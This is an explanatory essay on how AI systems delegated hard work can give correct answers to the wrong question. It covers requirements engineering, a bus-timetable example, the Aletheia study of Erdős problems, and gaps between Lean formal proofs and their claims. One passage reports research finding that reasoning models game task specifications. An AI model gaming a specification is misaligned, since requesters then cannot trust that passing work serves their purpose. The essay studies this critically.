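# Correct answers to the wrong question in delegating work to superhuman AI

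## How a correct answer can fail its purpose

People have always delegated work to employees and contractors, and they now also delegate it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which write software, analyse data and draw up plans from requests in ordinary words. An AI system is superhuman at a task when its work goes beyond what any person could have done. The person who asked for the work often cannot follow it either, and must rely on a check, such as a test or a proof, to decide whether to accept the result. A result can pass the check and still be useless for the job the person had in mind. Software engineers and statisticians were writing about this problem decades before AI systems could do the work.

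The requester is the person or body that delegates the task. The purpose is what the requester wants the result for, even if no one has stated it. The request is the wording, formula or test that the AI receives, and the criterion is the standard for checking its answer. An answer is correct if it meets the criterion, and it fits if it serves the purpose. A correct answer may not fit, and an incorrect one may fit well enough to use. For example, a route that takes a minute longer than the shortest one still gets the lorry to the depot.

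### From purpose to use

A person with a purpose makes a request, the AI interprets the request and answers it, and the answer is checked and then used. Part of the purpose can be lost at each step.

When people request work, they write down what comes to mind, leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and often replace what matters with something easier to count. Some do not yet know what they want. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, observes that users who see an early version of a system usually think of new things it should do, so the purpose can change during the work.

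The words of a request can allow more than one reading. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of whole numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes code for the first reading. If the requester meant the second, that code is a misreading, even though the words permit it.

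After interpreting a request, the AI can make plain mistakes in working out an answer, which checks are good at catching. It also makes choices when many answers satisfy the request. Whichever answer its search happens to find settles everything the requester left open, such as who bears the burden and how easily someone can change the result later.

A test suite tries a limited number of inputs, so many more programs pass it than satisfy the specification behind it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a case without cheating or carelessness, in which an AI agent misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests. The program and tests agree with each other, but both are wrong. The verdict of such a check can be accurate "but about something else" (*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, 2026).

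A correct answer can also fail at the last stage, when people use it. Easterbrook imagines the same password system working well in an office and failing in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call checking whether a product is correct "verification" and checking whether it fits its purpose "validation". The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his distinction as two questions: an engineer doing verification asks "am I building the product right?", and one doing validation asks "am I building the right product?"

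Easterbrook splits verification and validation into two checks each. Verification checks that the program satisfies its specification, and that the specification would meet the stated requirements if the stated facts about the world hold. Validation checks whether anybody missed a requirement, and whether anybody missed or misunderstood a relevant fact. If the specification is precise enough, checking the program against it is objective, and a machine could do it. Validation, he argues, is always subjective, because two competent people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the customer really needs. Lahiri makes much the same point about AI-written code, where a program can be checked against a specification but only the user can say whether the specification is right.

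### Domain facts, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a formula for how these pieces fit together. It comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives it as

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes how the machine should behave where it interacts with the world. K is the set of domain facts, which are true of that part of the world regardless of the machine. (Other authors write E, D or W for K.) The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so K, S ⊢ R means that R can be deduced from K and S alone. K and S must also be consistent, because in ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything. On Zave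 and Jackson's view, the requirements work is complete once someone has found a K and an S that together entail R, and building to S is then largely a technical matter. A requester who gives an AI a finished specification is delegating that technical part.

Facts about the world (K) are needed because machines rarely have direct contact with what people care about. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to come when a passenger presses a button, but the control software can only switch a motor and read some sensors. Facts about the lift connect the two, such as the fact that the car rises another eight inches after the motor cuts out. Some requirements still cannot be met. Ordinary lift equipment cannot cancel a passenger's request when that passenger gets out early, because it cannot detect which passenger has left.

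The formula also shows how an answer can satisfy S completely and miss R. One way is for K to be false. Easterbrook works through the control of reverse thrust on an airliner:

- R: the pilot can engage reverse thrust when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- K: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

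R follows from S and K in two steps, and testing the software against S would never reveal a fault. But wheels do not always turn on a wet runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Easterbrook counts the false assumption about the wheels as a major factor among several. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, says only that it might have been the cause.

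Adding assumptions to K can even hide the problem. In their course slides on the formula, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) consider a traffic light that never shows green in both directions at once. This alone doesn't imply that cars won't collide. The conclusion follows once K includes the statement that drivers obey the law and cars work properly, but adding that statement doesn't make the junction any safer. They recommend assessing how likely each assumption in K is to fail and how serious the consequences would be.

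A correct answer can also fail because the written specification leaves out part of R. Lahiri reports an example that a language model wrote in Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that code meets its stated conditions. The program was meant to find the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice, but it didn't require the program to return *all* the common elements. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated check then found that the empty list always satisfies it, so a program that always returns an empty list would be provably correct.

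That omission took one symbol to repair. Omissions about the world are harder to fix because, as Jackson points out, any number of considerations may bear on a statement about it. Easterbrook gives the extreme example of a family of mice that stows away in the wheel compartment and uses the wheels for exercise in flight.

*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) notes a further limit. The formula separates solutions that satisfy R from those that do not, but it provides no way to compare two that both satisfy R. Someone who asks for the best solution must therefore supply the ranking by naming a quantity to maximize or minimize.

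### The bus timetable

In an invented case, a district council runs 60 bus departures a day over 900 minutes. Fifty serve the town, which has 1,960 passengers, and ten serve a hill village, which has 40. A trip takes the same time on either route. The council wants people without cars to be able to reach work, school and the hospital without losing half a day. It asks an AI for the timetable that gives the lowest average waiting time with the present fleet.

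The AI takes "waiting" to mean minutes spent standing at the stop. Town passengers arrive at random, so each has probability h/900 of arriving in a given gap of h minutes between buses and then waits h/2 on average. Their mean wait is therefore the sum of the squared gaps divided by 1,800. Equal gaps minimize that sum, giving a mean wait of 450/n minutes for n departures. Villagers know their timetable and arrive five minutes early, so today's average across all passengers is 8.9 minutes. Moving a bus from the village to the town always shortens the town's wait, and a village with no buses has no passengers to count in the average. The AI therefore gives all 60 departures to the town, which lowers the average to 7.5 minutes, and supplies a valid proof that no other timetable does better.

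The timetable is correct, and it fails the council in three respects.

The answer rests on a misreading of the council's request, which meant all the time people lose to the timetable, including the hour between the end of a hospital appointment and the bus home. With buses every 90 minutes, a villager loses 45 minutes on average, wherever they spend them. The answer also optimises the wrong quantity. An average over present passengers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for how well the buses serve the district, and it excludes people who gave up on the bus years ago. Finally, the answer leaves out the requirement that the village keep a service, which nobody at the council wrote down because nobody there imagined a timetable without one.

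Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. The table shows this by listing the best timetable for each version of the request. The last row assumes that another 160 villagers would ride if the service suited them.

| Version of the request | Best number of village buses | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes at the stop, present passengers | 0 | 7.5 |
| The same, but every place keeps a bus | 1 | 7.6 |
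| All time lost to the timetable, present passengers | 8 | 9.6 |
| All time lost, including 160 villagers who would ride | 15 | 11.9 |

A council that noticed only the missing village and asked for it back would get one bus a day.

In the formula, the request is S, and it yields what the council wants only if K includes the strange assumptions that people lose time only while waiting at the stop and that last year's tickets list everyone who needs to travel. Nobody wrote these assumptions down, so nobody had occasion to reject them. The ticket counts would go out of date in any case. Jackson warns that a new system changes the world around it, including traffic patterns and human habits, in ways that are hard to predict. Villagers who lose their bus will buy cars or move away, and next year's counts will then make it look as if the village never needed a bus.

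If waiting means all the time lost by present passengers, the old timetable, which nobody had optimised, averages 9.72 minutes, about seven seconds more than the best possible 9.61. The statistician John Tukey had this kind of comparison in mind in *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) when he told data analysts to prefer an approximate answer to the right question, even a vague one, over "an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise", because an analyst's knowledge of what the problem really is will be approximate at best. Tukey was writing against colleagues who treated statistics as a search for optimal procedures. He pointed out that an optimum depends on assumptions and criteria, which someone has to use judgement to choose. He thought people could safely ignore how their assumptions relate to anything outside only in pure mathematics.

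### When the requester cannot follow the work

People who do a task themselves, or watch a colleague do it, correct many of these faults without much thought. A planner filling in the timetable by hand would come to the village's row, remember who lives there and phone the council. Lahiri observes that programmers likewise settle an ambiguous request by knowing the field and talking to the customer. As AI tools have taken over more of the coding, he writes, the person's role has changed from author to supervisor, and in some cases to a consumer who never looks at the code. Sion and April argue that because agents write more code than anyone can review line by line, people have to inspect evidence about the code instead. In mathematics, computers already check proofs too long for anyone to read.

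A bus timetable is short, so a councillor might well notice that a village is missing from it. But the timetable wouldn't show how the AI had interpreted "waiting" or which people it had counted. In a plan for a national power grid, a reader wouldn't be able to spot a missing village either.

Greater ability does not close this gap by itself. Sion and April split the formula into two conditions. The program must satisfy the specification S, and S together with K, the assumed facts about the world, must yield R. Verification can close the gap between the program and S, and a superhuman system may close it completely. The gaps between S and R and between the assumed world and the real one remain, because both concern whether S and K were the right things to check against. Sion and April leave those two gaps to human approval and to what people learn once the software is running. In *Towards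 Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg identify the same weakness as a major concern about superhuman AI, since even a benevolent system may do serious harm if people cannot state its objective precisely.

A more capable system might also be better at guessing what people mean. It could have asked the council about the village. But no test suite or proof can confirm a guess about an unwritten purpose. Only the requester can, and they may no longer understand the work well enough to see what the guess has changed.

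## Answering a different question from the one meant

In most kinds of work, it is hard to tell a correct answer to the wrong question from a plain mistake. Mathematicians can do so more easily, because they can check whether a proof is valid before asking whether it answers the intended question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, made both checks when they tested their AI system, Aletheia, on several hundred problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports that Aletheia gave 63 technically correct answers, 50 of which answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

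### How a request acquires an unintended reading

Some technical words have several accepted meanings. Convolution, for example, combines two sequences of numbers into a new one. Additive convolution makes the nth term of the new sequence from pairs of positions that add up to n, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to n. Combining the sequence 1, 1, 1, … with itself gives a sixth term of 5 with additive convolution and 4 with Dirichlet convolution. Feng and colleagues list convolution among the terms that Aletheia confused.

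The answer to a problem can depend on which meaning of a term is chosen. Erdős problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. That share may never settle down as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper density (the highest level to which the share keeps returning) and lower density (the lowest). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open.

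Specialists usually know from context which meaning applies, or they look it up. In 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects Erdős's problems, and he explains its conventions there. Aletheia did not have these conventions, and Feng and colleagues trace most of its misinterpretations to their absence. Its readings of the terms were valid, but a person who had browsed the site would have known to choose different ones.

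Errors in the source are another cause. Bloom's site had sometimes miscopied a problem or dropped a condition, and sometimes Erdős himself had. A lost condition nearly always makes a problem easier to settle, because more objects then qualify, either as the example the problem asks for or as a counterexample to its claim.

Other requests were vague from the start. *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026) is a discussion of the study on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean. In it, Ralf Stephan remarked that Erdős had hidden assumptions that made his problems consistent and worthwhile, but that in many cases nobody can work out an unambiguous statement from his writing alone.

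When a question can be read in two ways, the system is more likely to answer the easier version. It may get stuck on one version and make progress on the other, and it will hand in whichever it finishes. Anyone who checks the answer against only the wording of the question has no reason to reject it.

### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

Aletheia is a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Between 2 and 9 December 2025 the team ran it on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. In practice, "open" there means only that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

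The team could not read all 700 attempted proofs, so they filtered them. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which assesses solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then removed those they judged wrong, accepting some errors so they could work quickly. Specialists on the team closely examined the remaining 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

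| Outcome | Number | Share of gradable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers passed by Aletheia's verifier | 212 | |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| Gradable answers | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct and on the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Fifty of the technically correct answers (79%) missed the question. Feng and colleagues call them mathematically meaningless because they rest on interpretations that do not capture what Erdős intended. The misread problems often, but not always, had trivial solutions.

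At least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers must have dropped out before the specialists' close review, which covered only 27, presumably because a non-specialist could already see that the problem as interpreted was too easy to be what Erdős wanted. Ruling out others took much longer. The team describe the last stage, in which they searched for earlier solutions and checked whether each answer addressed the intended problem, as the longest and hardest part of the project. The count of meaningful answers had been substantially higher before it, and the count of apparently new solutions eventually fell from nine to five. The totals fell again when the team circulated the solutions privately among outside experts. None of these late losses came from finding a mistake in a proof.

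For eight of the 13 remaining answers, a solution already existed in the literature. The team's experts judged that none of the five apparently new solutions would make a research paper by itself. All 13 would be useful for correcting the site's records, but they offer little to someone hoping for important new mathematics.

Feng and colleagues think formal verification, in which a computer checks each proof, cannot help with misinterpreted problems or with tracing earlier solutions. An expert would still have to judge whether the formal claim expresses the intended one. In Asher's thread, Joseph Myers, another participant, pointed out that formal proofs could at least separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones. That would have saved much reading but left the 50 misreadings mixed in with the 13 answers people wanted. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the study, wrote in the same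 thread that he had pushed for automatic translation into formal language, but that the team rejected the idea because checking the translated statements would take too much effort.

### Two problems that Erdős worded badly

One of the misreadings was Erdős's own. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours its points need so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them. The problem asks whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) although its finite pieces are sparsely connected. Precisely, for every ε > 0, each piece with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

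Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, but in which any finite piece needing k colours (for k of at least 3) has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. So a large finite piece with n points needs at most log log n + 3 colours (logarithms to base 2). When it is coloured this way, the points with the most common colour form an independent set of at least n / (log log n + 3) points. For large n that is more than n^(1−ε), because log log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

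The argument is sound and the problem it solves is not trivial, so the answer gave little cause for suspicion. Then outside experts told the team that the problem on the website was not the one Erdős intended. The site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another 1995 paper. For a stronger version of the problem, Feng and colleagues give the missing condition, that the graph must also have only ℵ₁ points. A different internal model had solved that stronger version as worded, using a graph with more than ℵ₁ points.

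A similar flaw in problem 124 had been easier to notice because the problem as worded followed trivially from known results, and people tend to reread a question when the answer comes too easily. Problem 75 was not so easy to answer, and it took someone who knew the earlier papers to find the fault.

Nobody had settled what the question was in problem 728 until an answer arrived. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Erdős and his co-authors asked how large the gap a + b − n can be. Without further conditions, it can be arbitrarily large. If a equals n, for instance, the gap is b and both products are n! × b!, so the first always divides the second. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, notes that a condition such as a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n excludes easy cases of this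 kind.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof. He had given an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. The proof resolved one version of the problem, but the wording on the website was vague and it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Participants in the site's forum discussed what he had probably meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to the version the forum had identified as the intended one. It said yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The theorem says that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, even when a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n.

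The mathematician Terence Tao, who followed the discussion, wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that the AI had solved it in the spirit that the website's community had reconstructed. In a later post, Tao said that the original wording had allowed some unwanted "trivial" solutions. People saw from the first answer what the question had failed to rule out, much as Easterbrook's software users thought of new requirements when they saw an early version of a system. Lean could confirm both proofs, but people had to judge that only the later one resolved the problem. They couldn't ask Erdős what he had meant, so their version of the problem is a well-informed guess.

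### Why correctness checks let misreadings through

Even if a system rarely misreads requests, most of its correct answers can be answers to misread requests. Suppose it misreads a request with probability m. If it does, it solves the misread version with probability q. If it reads the request as intended, it solves the intended version with probability p. Suppose too that the check accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one.

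The probability that a request is misread and then solved is mq. The probability that the system reads the request properly and solves it is (1 − m)p. Every accepted answer belongs to one of these two groups, so the share of correct answers that miss the question is

mq / (mq + (1 − m)p).

Suppose a system misreads 10% of requests (m = 0.10), solves 70% of the questions it misreads, as it understood them (q = 0.70), and solves 2% of the questions it reads as intended (p = 0.02). These values are an illustration and not estimates for any system. Out of 1,000 requests, the system misreads 100 and solves 70 of them. It reads the other 900 as intended and solves 18. The check accepts these 88 answers, and 70 of them, or about 80%, answer the wrong question.

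If only p changes, the share changes a great deal.

| Chance of solving the intended version (p) | Correct answers that miss the question |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 10% |

Suppose a system misreads a fraction m of requests, and solves the problem with probability q when it has misread the request and p when it has read it as intended. Among its correct answers, the ratio of those that address the wrong question to those that address the right one is m/(1 − m) multiplied by q/p. If the misread and intended versions are equally hard, q equals p and the share of correct answers that address the wrong question is m. If the misread versions are easier, checking answers for correctness raises that share above m, because most attempts at a hard intended problem fail and are discarded. This may well happen with requests that people send to a superhuman system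 because nobody else can handle them.

A stricter check doesn't help, since the formula already assumes a perfect one. In the Aletheia study, discarding the 137 flawed answers raised the proportion that addressed the intended problem from 6.5% to 21%, and further checking of the proofs could not have raised it more. A better solver raises p, which helps up to a point, but a system that solved everything it attempted would still answer the wrong question in a fraction m of cases unless it also got better at reading requests.

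For 700 problems, the illustrative values predict 49 correct answers to misread problems and about 13 to problems read as intended, very close to Aletheia's 50 and 13. Other combinations, such as m = 0.5, q = 0.14 and p = 0.037, fit equally well, so the match is little evidence for these particular values. The study does show that Aletheia answered an unintended version of at least 50 of the 700 problems, or 7%, but nobody knows how often it misread a problem and then failed to solve it.

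The formula also treats m as fixed, but m may rise with difficulty. Suppose that when a system reads a problem as intended and fails to solve it, it switches to an easier reading one time in five. With the other values as in the first example, the share of correct answers that address the wrong question rises from 80% to 91%.

### Database queries and everyday requests

People who analyse data often have no one like an Erdős specialist to consult, and may not be sure what they want. Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* that users often explore data without a clear idea of what it contains or which questions they can meaningfully ask of it. They add that most visualization tools treat data as a single table, even when it was joined from several, and that hiding the joins introduces subtle errors of meaning.

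Suppose a shop has three orders, worth £100, £50 and £30, and the £100 order went out in two parcels. The manager asks an AI system for total sales. It writes a query that joins the orders table to the parcels table, so the £100 order appears in two rows. The query returns £280, which is the correct total of order values counted once per parcel, but the manager wanted £180. The query would still pass a test that checked whether it ran and added up the column correctly.

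For requests like this, the intended version is usually about as easy as the misread one, so q and p are close and the share of wrong-question answers stays near m, much lower than Aletheia's. But the errors are harder to notice, because £280 looks as plausible as £180, whereas a trivial proof of a famous problem makes mathematicians suspicious. Few people would spend days checking which question a sales figure answers.

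Software requests have the same weakness, as Lahiri's two readings of "remove duplicates" show. A programmer who tests the code on a list without repeated numbers will get the same result under either reading. A list with one repeated number would expose the difference, provided the person choosing the test has thought of the other reading.

Ordinary word problems give some evidence of how language models treat faulty requests. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave ten models, all now old, 363 maths problems that had no valid solution as worded, without warning them of this. In one example, Lily receives three cookies, eats five, and then receives three more. Many models answered that she has one left, computing 3 − 5 + 3. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, noticed the flaw in 33% of the problems, and in 96% when given a hint that the problem might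 be faulty. It could apparently find most of the faults but did not look for them unprompted, though agreeing with a hint is also easier than noticing a fault alone. The scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of faulty problems, because the researchers selected problems whose flaw GPT-4 had at first missed.

### Newer models and intended readings

More recent work has measured specification gaming, a problem close to misreading in which a model satisfies the letter of a task in a way its designer did not intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy (2026) tested models in settings that include customer service, data entry, an email assistant, sales and coding. They found that training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers, increases specification gaming.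 A model may game a task while understanding what the designer wanted, so the result does not show that newer models misread more often. But it does give a reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will lead them to the intended reading.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, problem 741 was ambiguous because of the word "density" in its statement. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and for problem 138 it settled only a variant, though one that Erdős had also posed.

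Adamczewski and Bloom decided beforehand how to interpret each problem in their own benchmark. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems open in August 2026. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he picked the one that seemed closest to its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. Each model had to prove or disprove that exact formal statement, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the conjectures at least once.

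No model could score by solving an easier version, so these results measure p and leave m unknown. Bloom and whoever wrote the formal statements interpreted the problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, says its confidence in the solutions depends on those statements being correct, and that it was still seeking expert review of 18 statements that AI had written.

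Misreadings also do the most damage at success rates as low as 3%. If a system attempted problems this hard in their original wording, with p at 0.03 and q still at an illustrative 0.70, and misread 10% of them, about 72% of its correct answers would be to the wrong question. If it misread only 1%, about 19% would be.

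## Machine-checked proofs and the statement they check

Epoch AI's worry about its formal statements applies to every proof that a computer checks. A formal statement is a claim written in a language a computer can process, and a formal proof is an argument for that claim in the same language. Once a computer accepts the proof, the requester can be nearly certain that the statement is true, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. The requester still has to check whether the statement is the one they meant.

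In 2026 AI companies released formal proofs of hundreds of results, including some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### What Lean checks

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s for checking that software works as intended, and mathematicians later adopted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's kernel, a small section of code that tests each step of a proof against basic axioms of logic. The kernel checks proofs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

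A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs, and a statement can stand in the file without a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). After loading Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the code defines a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With ordinary superscripts it reads

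∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

or, in words, "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It compiles anyway, because a false statement is still a well-formed one. To repair it, the author would have to add the condition that a and b are at least 1.

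No proof of the faulty version will compile, so a requester who insists on a proof will eventually learn that something is wrong. But if the requester asks an AI to prove *or disprove* the statement, the AI can return a one-line counterexample, which the kernel will accept. This answer is correct but has no bearing on Fermat's theorem, and the requester may not notice the mistake.

According to the Lean reference manual, a passed check means the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The check catches unfinished proofs, including those that use "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing argument, and accidental bugs in the tools that help people write proofs. The manual adds that the check is meaningful only to someone who believes the formal statement matches its intended meaning and trusts the people who wrote the imported libraries.

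A set of university course notes, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, lists three kinds of statement that miss the author's intention and can still have a valid proof:

- A vacuous statement has conditions that nothing satisfies. "Every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7" is a theorem, because no such primes exist.
- An over-constrained statement has extra conditions and so proves less than its author claims. "Every prime from 3 to 100 is odd" doesn't establish that every prime above 2 is odd.
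- An under-constrained statement proves more than is true of the thing its author had in mind. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. A shop that recorded its stock in natural numbers could prove that no sale ever takes the stock below zero, even after selling five items from a shelf of three.

The mistake in Buzzard's formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is the least dangerous kind, because it made the statement false and therefore unprovable. In all three cases on the list, however, the proof checker accepts the proof.

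### Claim, artefact and verdict

The announcement that "the proof is checked in Lean" involves a claim, Lean code and a verdict. The claim is what the requester wants to know, in ordinary mathematical language. The code includes the formal statement, the definitions it relies on and the proof. The verdict is the computer's acceptance or rejection of that code. The announcement can mislead if the formal statement means something other than the claim, or if the report that the code passed is mistaken.

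The verdict can mislead in several ways. The code might assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. The kernel might have a soundness bug, which lets a false theorem through. Lean has had one, and a post-mortem on it appeared in August 2026. Or perhaps nobody outside the company that produced the code has managed to run it. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of generated code. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

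Better tools can close most of this gap. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

It is harder to check by machine that a formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express, because the claim is in ordinary language and somebody has to compare the two. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated-looking statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, so the name is no guide to what a statement means. Lean also lets people redefine the natural numbers, or the basic operations on them, so a line can look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something quite different. A careful reader therefore has to check both the statement and the definitions it depends on.

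### Code that proves less than the paper

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. A reader might conclude that the papers with code are safe.

That doesn't follow. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never said that the code did. It presented the code as accompanying each paper, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the translations were incomplete.

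One of the papers claims to prove all cases of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls even that an impressive achievement.

The 38 theorems may still be true, but they have the same standing as a theorem in a paper with no code. For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically tested the match when Buzzard wrote in November, though he had no reason to expect the tests to fail. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can't tell which situation applies.

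### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At a singularity, the solution breaks down because an infinitesimally small part of the fluid starts to move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that another AI model took 17 more hours to put the result into Lean.

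The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether such breakdowns can happen. Under its official description of the problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, a proof of any one of four statements settles the problem. In statements A and B, solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, A in unbounded space and B in a space that repeats periodically. In statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a smooth solution can fail to exist in those two settings. OpenAI proved C and D.

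In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and a force sets it moving. Without a force, a fluid at rest stays at rest, so everything that happens in the example depends on the force. The result leaves A and B undecided because it doesn't show whether a moving fluid with no force acting on it can break down.

People had disagreed about the force from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof and says it will not claim the Millennium Prize* calls it the main issue, and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign that the company doubted whether its result met the formal criteria. The wording of options C and D is evidence against this guess about motive, as is Fefferman's statement to Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

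OpenAI's proof therefore answers the question as the institute wrote it, which allows for an outside force. Whether it is the answer a person wanted depends on why they cared about the problem. Fefferman says that when a fluid breaks down beside a boundary, the boundary may be responsible, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Someone who cares about the problem for that reason could say that an outside force may also be responsible, and would still be waiting for an answer. An engineer would get little from a proof with or without a force, because the equations treat fluids as perfectly smooth and real fluids consist of molecules.

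### Navier–Stokes on paper and in Lean

OpenAI published a written paper on the Navier–Stokes result alongside the Lean code, which it described as a formalization of the results in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two and found that they contain different arguments. They object that the Lean code therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

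They begin with a school-level example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem, which is true, is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument they supplied for it was wrong because it factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. They gave the theorem and the bad argument to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

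The kernel checked that code correctly, and the theorem is true, but a student who wanted to know whether their own argument worked would have been misled. In another example, ChatGPT received a correct argument and returned a different correct one. These are single exchanges that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they show that a translation can change the argument but not how often it does.

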